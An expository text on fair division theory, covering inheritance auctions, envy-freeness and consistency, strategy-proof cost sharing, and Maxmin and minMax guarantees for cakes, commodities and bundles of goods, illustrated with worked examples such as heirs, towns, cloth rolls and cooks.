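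If the painting is a portrait of a grandparent that nobody outside the family would buy, p = 0 may be better. No heir can then get more than the portrait would be worth to her if she owned it alone. At the other extreme, p = H fits the view that the heirs jointly own whatever value the painting creates and should split it equally. Heirs with high values prefer a low p and heirs with low values prefer a high one, so the heirs should, if possible, agree on p before they know their values.

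### When another heir turns up

The auction from the previous section, in which the winner pays one nth of her bid to each of the others, gives each of the three heirs 30. This is the envy-free division that is worst for the winner. Tadenuma and Thomson (1993), in *The fair allocation of an indivisible good when monetary compensations are possible*, showed that this auction is essentially the only envy-free rule for a single object under which a new arrival never helps some of those already present while hurting others. When Dora joins the three heirs, everyone gets 22.5 instead of 30 if she values the painting at 40, and 40 if she values it at 160.

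Suppose the heirs instead use the envy-free division that is best for the winner, which gives Ann 50 and the others 20 each. If Dora joins and values the painting at 84, Ann has to pay 21 to each of the other three and keeps 27, while Bob and Cem get 21 instead of 20.

No envy-free rule satisfies the stronger requirement that nobody should ever gain when another heir arrives to share the same painting. If Ann and Bob both value the painting at 90 and Cem values it at 10, the only envy-free divisions give everyone 30. Cem would have only 10 as the sole heir, so he gains from sharing.

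The identical-preferences bound is compatible with this stronger requirement. Thomson describes a rule of Moulin's that splits the value of the painting in layers. In the original example, all three heirs value it at 30 or more, so they split the first 30 equally. Ann and Bob split the next 30, and Ann keeps the last 30. Ann, Bob and Cem end up with 55, 25 and 10. This division meets all three bounds and the ceilings for p = 0, and under the rule no arrival can make an existing heir better off. But Cem, who gets 10 in cash, envies Bob, who gets 25. *Equal split guarantee solution in economies with indivisible goods* (Beviá Baeza, 1994), which uses another name for the same bound, shows that such a rule also exists for a single object if utility isn't quasi-linear.

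### When some agents leave with their shares

A rule is *consistent* if any division that satisfies it still does so after some agents leave with their shares and the others apply the rule to what remains. The layered division above shows that the identical-preferences bound is not consistent. If Ann leaves with the painting, Bob and Cem have 35 in cash between them, so the bound for each becomes 17.5, but Cem has only 10.

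Beviá Baeza proved that the largest consistent part of the bound is no-envy. This follows from the results above. If a division meets the bound in every subgroup, it meets it in every pair. For pairs, the bound is equivalent to no-envy, so nobody envies anyone. Conversely, an envy-free division remains envy-free when some agents leave, so it still meets the bound.

One can also try to restore consistency by approving more divisions instead of fewer. Beviá Baeza's main result is that if one starts with all efficient divisions that meet the bound, one must add every other efficient division, however unfair. To see why, suppose Bob has everything Ann might want. Add Dora, who has an object that she loves and the other two would hate to own. Ann's list of possibilities now includes being assigned that object, which lowers her bound so much that even her meagre share meets it. The rule must then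 approve the division among the three and, by consistency, the division between Ann and Bob once Dora has left. The result still holds if all the objects are identical, but not if there is only one object.

Consistency also makes it hard to choose among envy-free divisions. Tadenuma and Thomson proved in *No-Envy and Consistency in Economies with Indivisible Goods* (1991) that a consistent rule that approves only envy-free divisions must approve all of them, unless it treats equivalent divisions differently. A single object is an exception, since the auction outcome is consistent.

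### When agents must have a reason to tell the truth

All this assumes that the agents' preferences are known. Suppose three towns, Alder, Birch and Cedar, must choose which of them will host a waste site. Hosting would cost them 30, 60 and 90 million respectively, so their bounds limit their shares of the cost to 10, 20 and 30 million. If the towns report their costs honestly, Alder can host the site and the other two can pay it 10 million each. But Alder can gain by exaggerating its cost.

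A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The only strategy-proof rules that always pick the cheapest host are the *Groves mechanisms*. Under these mechanisms, each town's welfare is an amount h, which depends only on the other towns' reports, minus the chosen host's cost. A town can't change its h, so it does best by telling the truth, which helps the rule pick the cheapest host.

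Yengin works out which of these mechanisms respect the identical-preferences bound. Let m be the lowest cost among the other towns. If a town's own cost is also m, its welfare is h − m and its bound is −m/n, so h must be at least (n − 1)m/n. Since h can't depend on the town's own report, this inequality must hold whatever the town's cost is. It also guarantees the bound in every case.

With the smallest possible h, Alder receives 40 and hosts the site, while Birch and Cedar pay 10 each, so somebody outside the group has to provide the other 20. In general, the subsidy is (n − 1)/n times the difference between the two lowest costs. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that no rule of this type always balances the budget. Yengin (2013) characterizes the Groves mechanisms that respect the bound when there are several objects to assign.

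The subsidy grows if the rule must also ensure that no town loses when another joins, which seems reasonable because an additional town can only lower the cost of the cheapest site. The mechanism above violates this, since Alder would come out 15 ahead if only Alder and Cedar took part, but is only 10 ahead once Birch joins. The cheapest mechanism that fixes this needs a subsidy of 60 instead of 20, and Yengin shows that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

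Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz's *Fair imposition* (2003) looks at a central authority that can impose a task on someone but doesn't want to pay for it. Their standard, *k-fairness*, requires that nobody bear more than one nth of the k-th lowest cost in the group. For k = 1 and k = 2, a Groves mechanism meets this standard exactly when it meets the identical-preferences bound, and both standards then require outside money. From k = 3 on, the authority can avoid a deficit. In the example, Alder then receives 30, Cedar pays 20 and Birch pays 30, which exceeds Birch's identical-preferences bound of 20. Birch and Cedar together pay 20 more than Alder receives, and the authority can't simply return this surplus without giving the towns a reason to lie.

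The budget can balance if truth-telling only has to be an agent's best strategy on average, given her beliefs about the others and assuming they also tell the truth. Fujinaka (2008), in *A Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism for fair division*, constructs a budget-balanced mechanism of this kind for one object. Its outcomes are envy-free, so they also meet the identical-preferences bound. However, the mechanism depends on what agents believe about each other, whereas a strategy-proof rule works whatever they believe.

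Without cash, truthfulness is easy to achieve, but the guarantee is no longer equal. Suppose people choose houses one after another in a fixed order, and Ann is third. If everyone had her preferences, she would get her third choice. With the actual preferences, at most two houses are gone when her turn comes, so she does at least as well. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) studies more general rules, in which earlier choices can affect who goes next, and shows that some of them also meet this lower bound when people may decline all the houses. In each case, nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, but the guarantee depends on a person's place in line, so it can be very different for two people with identical preferences.

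## Cakes and commodities without additivity or convexity

The guarantees for cakes assume that each person's values for the parts are additive, and those for commodities assume that preferences are convex. Someone who needs a plot large enough to build on violates the first assumption, and a lecturer who would rather teach two courses or none than one violates the second. When the group includes such people, the unanimity utility can be higher than any procedure can guarantee to everyone.

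### Two benchmarks

In *Guarantees in Fair Division*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin study a model that covers both cakes and commodities. The agents can divide the resource as finely as they like, and a small change in a share changes its utility only slightly. Receiving nothing has utility 0. The model assumes nothing else about preferences. Agents may like some parts and dislike others, and they can't throw anything away, so someone has to take the disliked parts, such as a firm's debts or the last hours of a shift. Commodities fit the model as a cake with one layer per commodity, where an agent cares only about how much of each layer she gets.

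Two utility levels matter in this model:

- An agent's *Maxmin* utility is what she gets if she divides the resource into n shares herself but picks last. She chooses the division whose worst share is best for her.
- Her *minMax* utility is what she gets if an opponent divides the resource and she picks first. The opponent chooses the division whose best share is worst for her.

In symbols, with the maximum and minimum outside the brackets taken over all divisions S₁, …, Sₙ,

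Maxmin(u; n) = max [min u(Sᵢ)] and minMax(u; n) = min [max u(Sᵢ)].

Maxmin is the same number as the unanimity utility, so no guarantee can exceed it.

Under additive utility, minMax and Maxmin both equal u(whole)/n. The n shares of any division are worth u(whole)/n on average, so the best share is worth at least that much and the worst at most that much. A division into n shares of equal value reaches both limits. If utility is not additive, the value of a share can differ from one equal-value division to another. It always lies between minMax and Maxmin, because it is the value of both the best and the worst share in its division.

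### Two people who can't both get their unanimity utility

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's first example has a single commodity. Suppose Ann and Bob must split 10 hours of work at a festival stall. Ann's utility from working x hours is x(12 − x), which is highest at 6 hours. Bob's is x(x − 6), so he dislikes shifts shorter than 6 hours, 3-hour shifts most of all, and enjoys longer ones.

If both were like Ann, each would work 5 hours and get a utility of 35. Any other split gives one of them less than 5 hours and therefore less than 35. If both were like Bob, one would do all the work and get 40, and the other would get 0. In any split someone works at most 5 hours, which is worth at most 0 to Bob. The Maxmin levels are therefore 35 for Ann and 0 for Bob.

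Bob gets 0 or more only if he works either 0 hours or at least 6. Ann then works either 10 hours, which is worth 20 to her, or at most 4, which is worth at most 32. So no division gives Ann at least 35 and Bob at least 0.

In the second example, having more cloth never lowers anyone's utility. Cem and Dora share a roll of blue cloth and an equally long roll of grey cloth. Cem makes two-coloured flags, which take equal amounts of both colours, so his utility from x rolls of blue and y rolls of grey is min(x, y). Dora needs all her flags to be the same colour, so her utility is max(x, y). Two people like Cem could each get 1/2 by taking half of each roll, and two people like Dora could each get 1 by taking one roll each. But Dora gets 1 only if she has a complete roll, which leaves Cem with none of that colour and a utility of 0.

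### Which steps of the earlier proofs fail

The proofs for cakes use additivity twice. First, additivity ensures that the unanimity utility is only 1/n of the value of the whole. This fails for Dora, who values each roll alone at 1 and both together at 1. Second, the procedures rely on additivity to ensure that if somebody leaves with a piece that an agent values at 1/n or less, the agent values what remains at (n − 1)/n or more. This fails for Cem. The blue roll alone is worth nothing to him, so he would let Dora leave with it, but the grey roll is then worth nothing to him either.

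Everyone can still receive an equal split of the commodities, but it may be worth less than the unanimity utility. The proof that it is worth as much requires the average of several shares to be at least as good as the worst of them, which can fail without convexity. Bob would rather work 0 or 10 hours than the average of 5, and Dora prefers either complete roll to half of each. Ann and Cem have convex preferences, so one agent with non-convex preferences is enough to make the unanimity utilities infeasible.

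Bogomolnaia and Moulin find the same problem with indivisible goods and cash, which the next section covers.

### Divide and choose for any number of agents

With two agents, divide and choose still lets the cutter secure her Maxmin, by making the cut whose worse share is worth the most to her. The chooser gets at least his minMax, because that is the least that the better of two shares can be worth to him. If Ann splits the shift into two 5-hour parts, Bob gets his minMax of −5. If Bob splits it into 0 and 10 hours, Ann takes the 10 hours and gets her minMax of 20.

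Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that minMax is a guarantee for any number of agents and any continuous utilities. Their proof uses Kuhn's extension of Steinhaus's three-person procedure:

1. The first agent in a fixed order divides the resource into as many shares as there are agents.
2. Each of the others names the shares that he accepts. The cutter accepts all of them.
3. The rule selects a group of agents that includes the cutter and gives each member a share that he accepts. Nobody outside the group may accept any of these shares. Among the groups that meet these conditions, the rule selects the largest.
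4. The group leaves, and the others repeat the procedure with what remains.

The condition in step 3 protects the agents who stay. Suppose Ann cuts a cake into pieces W, X, Y and Z. Bob and Eva accept only W, and Finn accepts W and X. If Finn left with W, Bob and Eva would have to share pieces they had rejected. The rule instead gives X to Finn and Y to Ann, and Bob and Eva divide W and Z.

The rule can always find a suitable group. It starts from an assignment that gives as many agents as possible a share they accept. If some agents have no share, it marks them and every share they accept. It then marks the agents who hold those shares, the other shares those agents accept, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. Every marked share has a holder, because otherwise the agents could pass shares along the chain so that one more of them gets an acceptable share.

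The unmarked agents then hold shares that no marked agent accepts, so they can leave with those shares. The cutter is always unmarked. She accepts every share, so if the marks reached her, they would reach every share. Every share would then have a holder, and no agent would be without one.

### The safe strategy

An agent's safe strategy is to accept exactly those shares worth at least his minMax in the original problem when he names shares, and to make shares that he values equally when he cuts.

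Suppose Bob follows this strategy and is still waiting for a share. He rejected every share already taken, so each is worth less than his minMax to him. Together with the shares now on offer, they form a division of the whole resource into n shares. The best share in any such division is worth at least his minMax to him, so it must be on offer and Bob can accept it. If Bob made the cut, all the shares on offer are equally valuable to him, so he can accept any of them. Bob therefore gets at least his minMax, whatever the others do.

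In Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi (2019), *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division*, the proof of the additive version separates the matching step from the assumptions about values. Each agent has a target, and the rule meets all the targets under two conditions:

- Each agent can cut the whole resource into n shares that all meet her target.
- If any k shares that fall short of her target have gone, she can cut the rest into n − k shares that all meet it.

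With additive values and a target of 1/n, the second condition follows by subtraction. With minMax as the target, it follows from the argument about Bob. With Maxmin as the target, it fails for Cem once Dora leaves with a complete roll.

The order of the agents matters, because the first cutter can secure her Maxmin but nobody else can secure more than minMax. The first cutter might propose the division that is worst for Bob, and the others might accept every share. Bob then gets one of these shares, none of which is worth more to him than his minMax. With additive values, being the cutter is a disadvantage instead, because a cutter who makes equal shares gets exactly 1/n while others may get more. For that case, Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi construct an efficiently computable version in which the order doesn't affect how much any agent values their own share.

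Kuhn's rule needs on the order of n² questions, more than the halving procedure for cakes. But it works even when parts of the resource are undesirable, and it reveals little about the agents' preferences. For example, people dividing a list of tasks never have to say which ones they enjoy.

### Why an agent can always cut shares of equal value

The safe strategy requires that an agent can always cut equally valuable shares. For additive utility, this follows from Lyapunov's theorem. For other utilities, a moving knife can sweep through the resource and turn it into a strip, so the agent only has to cut the strip into n intervals.

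The proof for two shares is short. As the cut moves from the left end of the strip to the right, the left part's value minus the right part's value goes from −u(whole) to u(whole), so at some cut in between the two parts have equal value.

With three shares, suppose first that the agent likes every interval at least as much as nothing. Each way to cut the strip into three intervals corresponds to a point in a triangle, and on each side of the triangle one particular interval is empty. Colour a point red if the first interval is worst or tied for worst, blue if the second is, and green if the third is. A point can have several colours. An empty interval is always among the worst, so one side is entirely red, one entirely blue and one entirely green. By the theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, some point has all three colours. In that division all three intervals are tied for worst,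 so they have the same value. The same argument works for any n.

If the agent dislikes some parts, an empty interval may be the best one, and the sides of the triangle no longer have fixed colours. Earlier proofs covered such utilities when n is a prime or a power of a prime. Avvakumov and Karasev (2020), in *Equipartition of a segment*, proved that equal-value divisions exist for every n, including numbers like 6 that are not prime powers.

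The proof splits n into its prime factors. To cut a strip into six intervals of equal value, one would like to cut it into two parts and then cut each part into three, with the same value in both halves. But a part may have several equal-value divisions, and the value per piece can differ between them. Bob, for example, can divide the 10 hours into three shifts of 3⅓ hours, worth −8.9 each, or into shifts of 2, 4 and 4 hours, worth −8 each. If the total were 6 hours, the second type of division would be two empty shifts and one of 6 hours, all worth 0. If it were slightly less, only the equal split would remain, worth about −8 per shift. The higher value therefore jumps from 0 to about −8 as the total falls below 6 hours.

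Avvakumov and Karasev avoid the jump by keeping all the possible values of each part instead of choosing one. They prove that any continuous path from below the graph of these values to above it must meet the graph. The graph of a continuous function has the same property, which is all the next step of the proof requires.

The step for a single prime p uses a counting argument. If an interval's value is its length, the only solution is to cut p intervals of equal length. There are (p − 1)! ways to label these from 1 to p, counting rotations of the labels as the same, and this number is not a multiple of p. As the utility gradually changes, the number of solutions, counted with plus and minus signs, changes only by multiples of p, so it never reaches zero.

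An envy-free division would also give every agent at least her minMax, because her share would be the best of n shares by her own measure. But envy-free divisions are harder to find when agents dislike some parts. According to Barman and Verma (2025), in *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations with Applications to Equitable Graph Partitioning*, if agents may also care about how the rest of the resource is divided, an envy-free division is guaranteed to exist only when the number of agents is a prime power. When agents care only about their own interval, Bogomolnaia and Moulin list other numbers of agents as an open question in the 2022 journal version of their paper. Barman and Verma settle part of this question by proving that an envy-free division exists for any number of agents if nobody dislikes the resource as a whole and two parts together are never worth more than the sum of their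 separate values. Kuhn's rule avoids the problem because each cutter only has to equalize the shares by her own measure.

### When raising one promise lowers another

The minMax guarantee can be far below Maxmin, and sometimes the gap can't be narrowed for everybody. In a two-person example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, Eva and Finn share the work on two projects, and whoever does more than half of the work on a project leads it. Eva wants to lead both projects or neither, while Finn wants to lead exactly one. If one of them leads exactly one project, so does the other, and if one leads both, the other leads neither, so Eva gets what she wants only when Finn doesn't.

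Let x and y be the fractions of the two projects that an agent does. Eva's utility could be 4(x − ½)(y − ½) and Finn's −4(x − ½)(y − ½), with negative values replaced by 0. (Eva gets 1 from doing nothing, but subtracting 1 from her utility would restore the convention that doing nothing is worth 0, without changing anything else.) Two people like Eva could both get 1 if one did all the work, and two people like Finn could both get 1 by taking a project each, so both types have a Maxmin of 1. The division that is ideal for one type gives the other 0, so both have a minMax of 0.

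No division gives both Eva and Finn more than 0, so every guarantee must be 0 for at least one of these two types. Divide and choose can give either of them 1 by letting that person cut, but the other then gets 0.

The journal version has an example in which more is always better. Three cooks share nine ingredients, one kilo of each. Each cook knows three recipes and wants to make as much as possible of a single dish. Each recipe takes equal amounts of three ingredients.

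| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cook | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Second cook | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |
| Third cook | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |

If all three cooks had the same recipes, each could make a full batch, so everyone's Maxmin is 1. But every recipe shares exactly one ingredient with each recipe of another cook. When one cook makes a full batch, every recipe the other two know is missing an ingredient, so they get 0, which is their minMax.

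The cooks can compromise in this case. If the first uses ingredients 1, 2 and 3, the second 2, 6 and 7, and the third 3, 5 and 7, then no more than two of them need the same ingredient, so they can all make half a batch. But suppose that a dish is worthless unless the cook has more than half a kilo of each ingredient. Then only one cook can make a dish of any value, so no procedure can guarantee all such cooks even a small fixed fraction of their Maxmin.

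### Moving knives for resources that everyone likes

If more is always better for everybody, simpler procedures than Kuhn's can guarantee at least minMax. One is the moving knife, which guarantees 1/n of the cake under additive values. Without additivity, an agent chooses in advance positions t₁, …, tₙ₋₁ that cut the knife's path into n pieces of equal value to her, and calls "stop" at tₖ if k − 1 others have already left.

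She would have called at tₖ₋₁ if fewer than k − 1 others had left by then, so the last of those k − 1 must have left at or before tₖ₋₁. If she gets the piece up to tₖ, it therefore contains her planned piece from tₖ₋₁ to tₖ and is worth at least as much. If she never calls first, the remainder contains her last planned piece. Either way, she gets a piece worth at least as much as each piece in one of her equal-value divisions, and that value is between her minMax and her Maxmin.

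The guarantee depends on the knife's path. If the knife moves through both rolls of cloth at the same speed, Cem and Dora both plan to call halfway, and each secures the utility of the equal split, 1/2. If it moves through the blue roll first and then the grey one, both plan to call where the colours meet. Dora then secures a utility of 1, but Cem secures 0.

If agents can only receive single intervals of such a strip, the gap between minMax and Maxmin disappears. Suppose an agent could cut a strip into n intervals worth v each, or into n intervals worth w each, with w greater than v. The first w-interval must end further right than the first v-interval, since otherwise it would be worth at most v. The second w-interval then starts further right than the second v-interval, so it must end further right too. The same holds for each following interval. But the last w-interval starts further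 right than the last v-interval and ends at the same point, so it is worth at most v, which contradicts w being greater than v.

All equal-value divisions of the strip therefore have the same value, which is both the minMax and the Maxmin. The unanimity utility is feasible again, because envy-free divisions into intervals exist when nobody dislikes any part, and they give everyone at least their minMax. But the restriction to intervals can make the unanimity utility much lower. On the strip with the blue cloth first, Cem's is 0 instead of 1/2.

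### Bid and Choose

A moving knife offers agents only pieces that lie along its path, so the result can be very inefficient. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *Bid and Choose* rules let agents pick any share of a certain size instead. The designer first chooses how to measure size, for example by weight or market price, and sets the size of the whole resource to 1. A clock then runs from 0 to 1:

1. The first agent to stop the clock, say at time t, chooses any share of size t and leaves.
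2. The clock continues. If the next agent stops it at time s, she chooses any share of size s − t from what remains and leaves.
3. This continues until one agent is left, who takes the rest.

An agent's bid is the time at which she plans to stop the clock. It is the smallest size she would accept if she could choose the share herself. With two agents, her safe bid is the size t at which she is indifferent between the best share of size t and the worst remainder the other agent could leave by taking a share of size t.

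Suppose each roll of cloth has a price of 1/2 and Cem's and Dora's utilities are multiplied by 10. If Cem stops the clock at t, his best share is t rolls of each colour, worth 10t. If Dora stops it at t, the worst she can do to him is take 2t rolls of a single colour, which leaves him 1 − 2t rolls of that colour and a utility of 10(1 − 2t). These utilities are equal at t = 1/3, so Cem secures about 3.3.

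Dora's best share of size t is 2t rolls of one colour, worth 20t. The worst remainder for her is 1 − t rolls of each colour, worth 10(1 − t). These values are also equal at t = 1/3, so she can guarantee herself about 6.7.

If both bid 1/3 and Cem wins the tie, he takes a third of each roll and leaves Dora two thirds of each. If Dora wins, she takes two thirds of one roll, and Cem can use the remaining third with a third of the other roll. Both outcomes give Cem 3.3 and Dora 6.7.

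Bogomolnaia and Moulin compare the guarantees for several utilities with the same prices and two agents, scaled so that the whole is always worth 10:

| Utility | 10·min(x, y) | 10·√(xy) | 5(x + y) | 5·√(2(x² + y²)) | 10·max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minMax | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bid and Choose | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maxmin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 10 |

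The first three utilities represent convex preferences, and the equal split gives these agents their Maxmin. The last two represent the opposite type, under which a mixture of two bundles is never better than the better of the two. The equal split gives agents of this type only their minMax, and Bid and Choose guarantees them more. With three agents, Bid and Choose guarantees someone like Dora 5, which is her full Maxmin, but guarantees Cem only 2. The equal split gives each of them 3.3.

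The rule treats all agents alike, unlike Kuhn's, but the designer's choice of prices can favour some preferences over others. If grey cloth made up a quarter of the total price and blue three quarters, the same calculation would give Cem 2 and Dora 8. Dora can buy a lot of grey cloth at the low price, while Cem's guarantee has to allow for another agent doing so. As the price of grey approaches zero, Cem's guarantee approaches his minMax of 0 and Dora's approaches her Maxmin of 10. Bogomolnaia and Moulin concede that this may give the designer too much flexibility.

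A similar rule works for a resource that everyone dislikes, such as a pile of chores. Agents drop out as the clock runs, and the last one to drop out takes a share of the size the clock has reached. Her bid is the largest share she is willing to accept.

### Which guarantees can't be improved

If everyone likes every commodity, the equal split is a tight guarantee even without convexity. Suppose some guarantee is at least the utility of the equal split for everybody and higher for Dora. Let all the other agents have preferences like Cem's, so that they need the commodities in the same proportions as the whole resource. Each of them must receive at least one nth of every commodity. That leaves Dora at most one nth of each, so she can't get more utility than the equal split gives her.

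We can't always promise each agent the better of the equal split and Bid and Choose. In the example with equal prices, Cem would be entitled to 5 and Dora to 6.7, but their utilities can't add up to more than 10, because if Cem has enough cloth for a utility of c, what is left gives Dora at most 10 − c.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin conjecture that their Bid and Choose guarantees are also tight, both for resources that everyone likes and for those that everyone dislikes. Neither Cem's nor Dora's promise can be raised while the other stays the same, because 3.3 and 6.7 add up to the maximum of 10, but the general conjecture remains open. In a May 2026 version of *Tight Guarantees in the Commons*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin write that "almost nothing is known about tight guarantees" for cakes without additivity and commodities without convexity.

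Others have asked what fraction of the Maxmin is feasible. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* (Aziz, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that values add up across goods, but lets the value of each good rise in any way with the amount received. For example, a community group that needs half of a hall to hold a dinner might have no use for less.

In general, n agents cannot be promised more than 1/n of their Maxmin. For example, suppose three groups share three halls. The first group values any hall at 1/3 if it has at least a third of the space, and at nothing if it has less. The other two groups get 1 from a complete hall and nothing from less. Everyone's Maxmin is 1, because three groups of the first type could each take a third of every hall, and three of the second type could take a hall each. If the second and third groups both get anything, they take two complete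 halls, and the first group is left with one, worth 1/3 to it.

Aziz and colleagues also give a procedure that promises everybody at least 1/(2n − 1) of their Maxmin. Call this level an agent's target. The procedure has two phases:

1. As long as some good is by itself worth the target to somebody, each agent who could reach her target with it names the smallest fraction that would be enough. The procedure serves the smallest demands first until the good can't satisfy another one. The agents it served leave, and any leftover part of the good goes with them.
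2. When every remaining good is worth less than the target to each remaining agent, the procedure puts complete goods into a bag one by one. As soon as the bag is worth the target to somebody, she takes it and leaves. The last agent gets everything that remains.

The second phase works because each bag is worth at most two targets to the agents who stay. The bag was worth less than one target to them before the last good was added, and that good was also worth less than one target. If all n agents are still there when this phase starts, the n − 1 bags taken before the last agent's turn are worth at most 2(n − 1) targets to her. Her Maxmin is 2n − 1 targets, so at least one target is left for her.

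The first phase doesn't hurt the agents who stay either. If k agents left with a good, anyone who stayed needed more than 1/(k + 1) of it to reach her target. In the division that gives her Maxmin, at most k of the n shares can contain that much of the good. Setting these aside leaves n − k shares for the n − k remaining agents, and removing the good lowers the value of each share by less than one target.

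For two agents, the best fraction that a procedure can promise is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2. Aziz and colleagues show that the full 1/n is feasible for two and three agents if each agent gets full value from a good when they receive at least a minimum amount of it and no value otherwise. The minimum may differ between agents and goods. Such results require values that add up across goods. The cooks who need more than half a kilo of each ingredient in a recipe violate this requirement, so no procedure can promise all of them a positive fraction.

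## Bundles of goods worth more or less than their parts, with cash

Knaster's procedure adds up an heir's bids for the separate goods. This sum misstates what a bundle is worth to her if she values a pair of candlesticks at far more than twice the value of one, or if a second car would be useless to her. Bogomolnaia and Moulin therefore let each agent put any money value on each bundle of goods. They assume only that an extra good never lowers the value of a bundle and that having no goods is worth 0. Agents can still pay each other any amount of cash.

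Suppose Ann and Bob inherit two identical candlesticks. Ann, an antiques dealer, values one at 10 and the pair at 100. Bob wants only one, for his desk, so he values one at 200 and the pair at 200. Giving each of them one candlestick produces the highest possible total value, 210.

### Three benchmarks

If all n agents had Ann's values u, they would split the goods into the n bundles with the highest total value, some of which may be empty, and use cash to give everyone the average. Payments add up to zero, so they can't raise the average. The unanimity utility, or Maxmin, is therefore 1/n of the value of the best partition:

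Maxmin(u; n) = (1/n) · max [u(S₁) + … + u(Sₙ)].

Ann's minMax is the same formula with the minimum instead of the maximum, because an opponent dividing the goods and the cash against her would choose the partition with the lowest total and set the payments so that all n shares were worth the same to her. Her proportional share, u(A)/n, is 1/n of the total for the partition that puts all the goods A in one bundle, so it lies between the other two.

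| Two agents, two candlesticks | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity utility (Maxmin) | 50 | 200 |
| Proportional share | 50 | 100 |
| minMax | 10 | 100 |

If values are additive, every partition has the same total and the three benchmarks coincide. Otherwise they usually differ, and two types of values are especially simple. Values are *subadditive* if two separate bundles are never worth less in total than the two combined, as for Bob. Splitting up the goods then never lowers the total, so minMax equals the proportional share. Values are *superadditive* if two separate bundles are never worth more in total than the two combined, as for Ann. Splitting up the goods then never raises the total, so the unanimity utility equals the proportional share, and no guarantee can promise Ann more than 50. (The 2025 version of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's paper prints the inequalities that define these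 two terms the wrong way round, but its results use the standard sense.)

The unanimity utilities of Ann and Bob add up to 250, which is more than the 210 available. The same problem arises with Frugal, who is satisfied by any one good, and Greedy, who needs them all. Frugal's unanimity utility is 1 and Greedy's is 1/2, but together they can create a total of only 1. This shortfall is too large for a small change in their values to eliminate.

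The good-by-good auction, which works well for additive values, also fails. Suppose Greedy values a set of four chairs at 100 and anything less at 0. If he bids 25 for each chair and wins only three, he pays 37.50 for them, receives 12.50 for the fourth and loses 25. Bidding on any chair risks a loss, so his only safe choice is to bid nothing for all four, which guarantees him 0.

The auction never guarantees anyone more than minMax. If an agent bids b(a) for each good a and wins exactly the bundle S, she may end up with as little as u(S) − b(S) + b(A)/n, where b(S) is the sum of her bids for the goods in S. If we average this amount over the n bundles of any partition of the goods, the bids cancel out, leaving the average value of the bundles. Her worst case is therefore at most this average for every partition, including the one with the lowest total value.

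### Any fixed partition gives a guarantee

Suppose the notary fixes a partition of the goods into bundles S₁, …, Sₙ in advance and promises each agent the average of her values for these bundles. The notary can always keep this promise, for the same reason as when each flatmate gets one room. If the agents rotate through the bundles, the total value, averaged over the n rotations, equals the sum of the promised amounts. At least one rotation therefore has a total value at least this high, and cash transfers can then give every agent at least what she was promised.

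If the fixed partition puts everything in one bundle, the promise is u(A)/n, so the proportional share is always feasible. The minMax share is also always feasible, because it never exceeds the promise from any fixed partition. Proving the same result for cakes required Kuhn's procedure.

An auction can deliver the promised share for any partition. Each agent names an amount of cash, positive or negative, to go with each bundle, so that the amounts add up to zero and she would be equally happy with any bundle and its cash. The auction then assigns the bundles to minimize the total cash requested. This total averages zero over all assignments, so the minimum is zero or less. Each agent receives her bundle with the cash she named for it, and the agents split any money left over equally. Only a truthful report guarantees an agent her promised share.

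### Should Frugal and Greedy get the same promise?

Bogomolnaia and Moulin argue that promising both Frugal and Greedy 1/2 is unfair. They imagine an impartial observer who doesn't know who else will share the goods. Whoever the other person is, they can create at least as much total value with Frugal as with Greedy, and typically much more. For example, if there are ten goods and the other person values each at 0.1, the highest total is 1.9 with Frugal but 1 with Greedy. The proportional share doesn't account for this difference, so Bogomolnaia and Moulin called it a "repugnant" interpretation of fairness in the 2022 version of their paper.

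They propose two requirements instead. A guarantee is *responsive* if it promises Frugal more than 1/n. It must then promise Greedy less than 1/n, because one Frugal and n − 1 Greedies can create a total value of only 1. A guarantee is *positive* if it promises something to everyone who puts any value on the goods. This protects Greedy, whose equal right to the goods should be worth something however inflexible he is. Among the fixed-partition guarantees, the proportional share is the only positive one and the only one that isn't responsive. Mixing it with another of these guarantees, for example by averaging the two, satisfies both requirements.

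There is also a case for the plain proportional share because it is tight, meaning nobody can be promised more unless somebody is promised less. Suppose a guarantee gave everyone at least the proportional share and gave Ann more than u(A)/n. Let the other n − 1 agents want only the complete set, which they value as highly as she does. Then no division produces total value greater than u(A), but the promises add up to more than u(A).

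An agent's flexibility doesn't always create value. When Frugal meets Greedy, the highest total is 1, the same as for two Greedy agents. If agents are guaranteed only their proportional share, a rule can reward Frugal for her flexibility when it creates value. A responsive guarantee must reward her even when it creates none, which leaves less for Greedy.

When Frugal and Greedy share, someone has to bear a loss, because the total is 1/2 less than the sum of their unanimity utilities. The proportional share makes Frugal bear all of it, since she drops from 1 to 1/2 while Greedy keeps his 1/2. Anyone who takes unanimity utilities as the benchmark has reason to split the loss differently, but anyone who starts from equal claims to the value of the whole does not.

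The proportional share is also easy to implement by auctioning all the goods as a single lot. Each agent submits one number, and an agent who bids truthfully never envies anyone, whatever the others do. But this bundled auction can waste a lot of value because one person gets everything.

### Divide and Choose with bids

With cash, n agents can bid for the advantage of being the one who divides the goods. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's version has three steps:

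1. Each agent bids to become the Divider. The highest bidder wins and pays 1/n of her bid to each of the others.
2. The Divider chooses a partition of the goods into n bundles.
3. All the agents, including the Divider, take part in the auction for that fixed partition.

The Divider can choose the partition she likes best, so the last step guarantees her Maxmin. Anyone else may face the partition that is worst for them, so it guarantees them only minMax. An agent who bids b therefore gets at least Maxmin − (n − 1)b/n if she wins and at least minMax + b/n if she loses. The first amount falls as b rises and the second grows, so the safe bid makes them equal. This bid is the difference between Maxmin and minMax, and it guarantees the agent

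(1/n) · Maxmin + ((n − 1)/n) · minMax.

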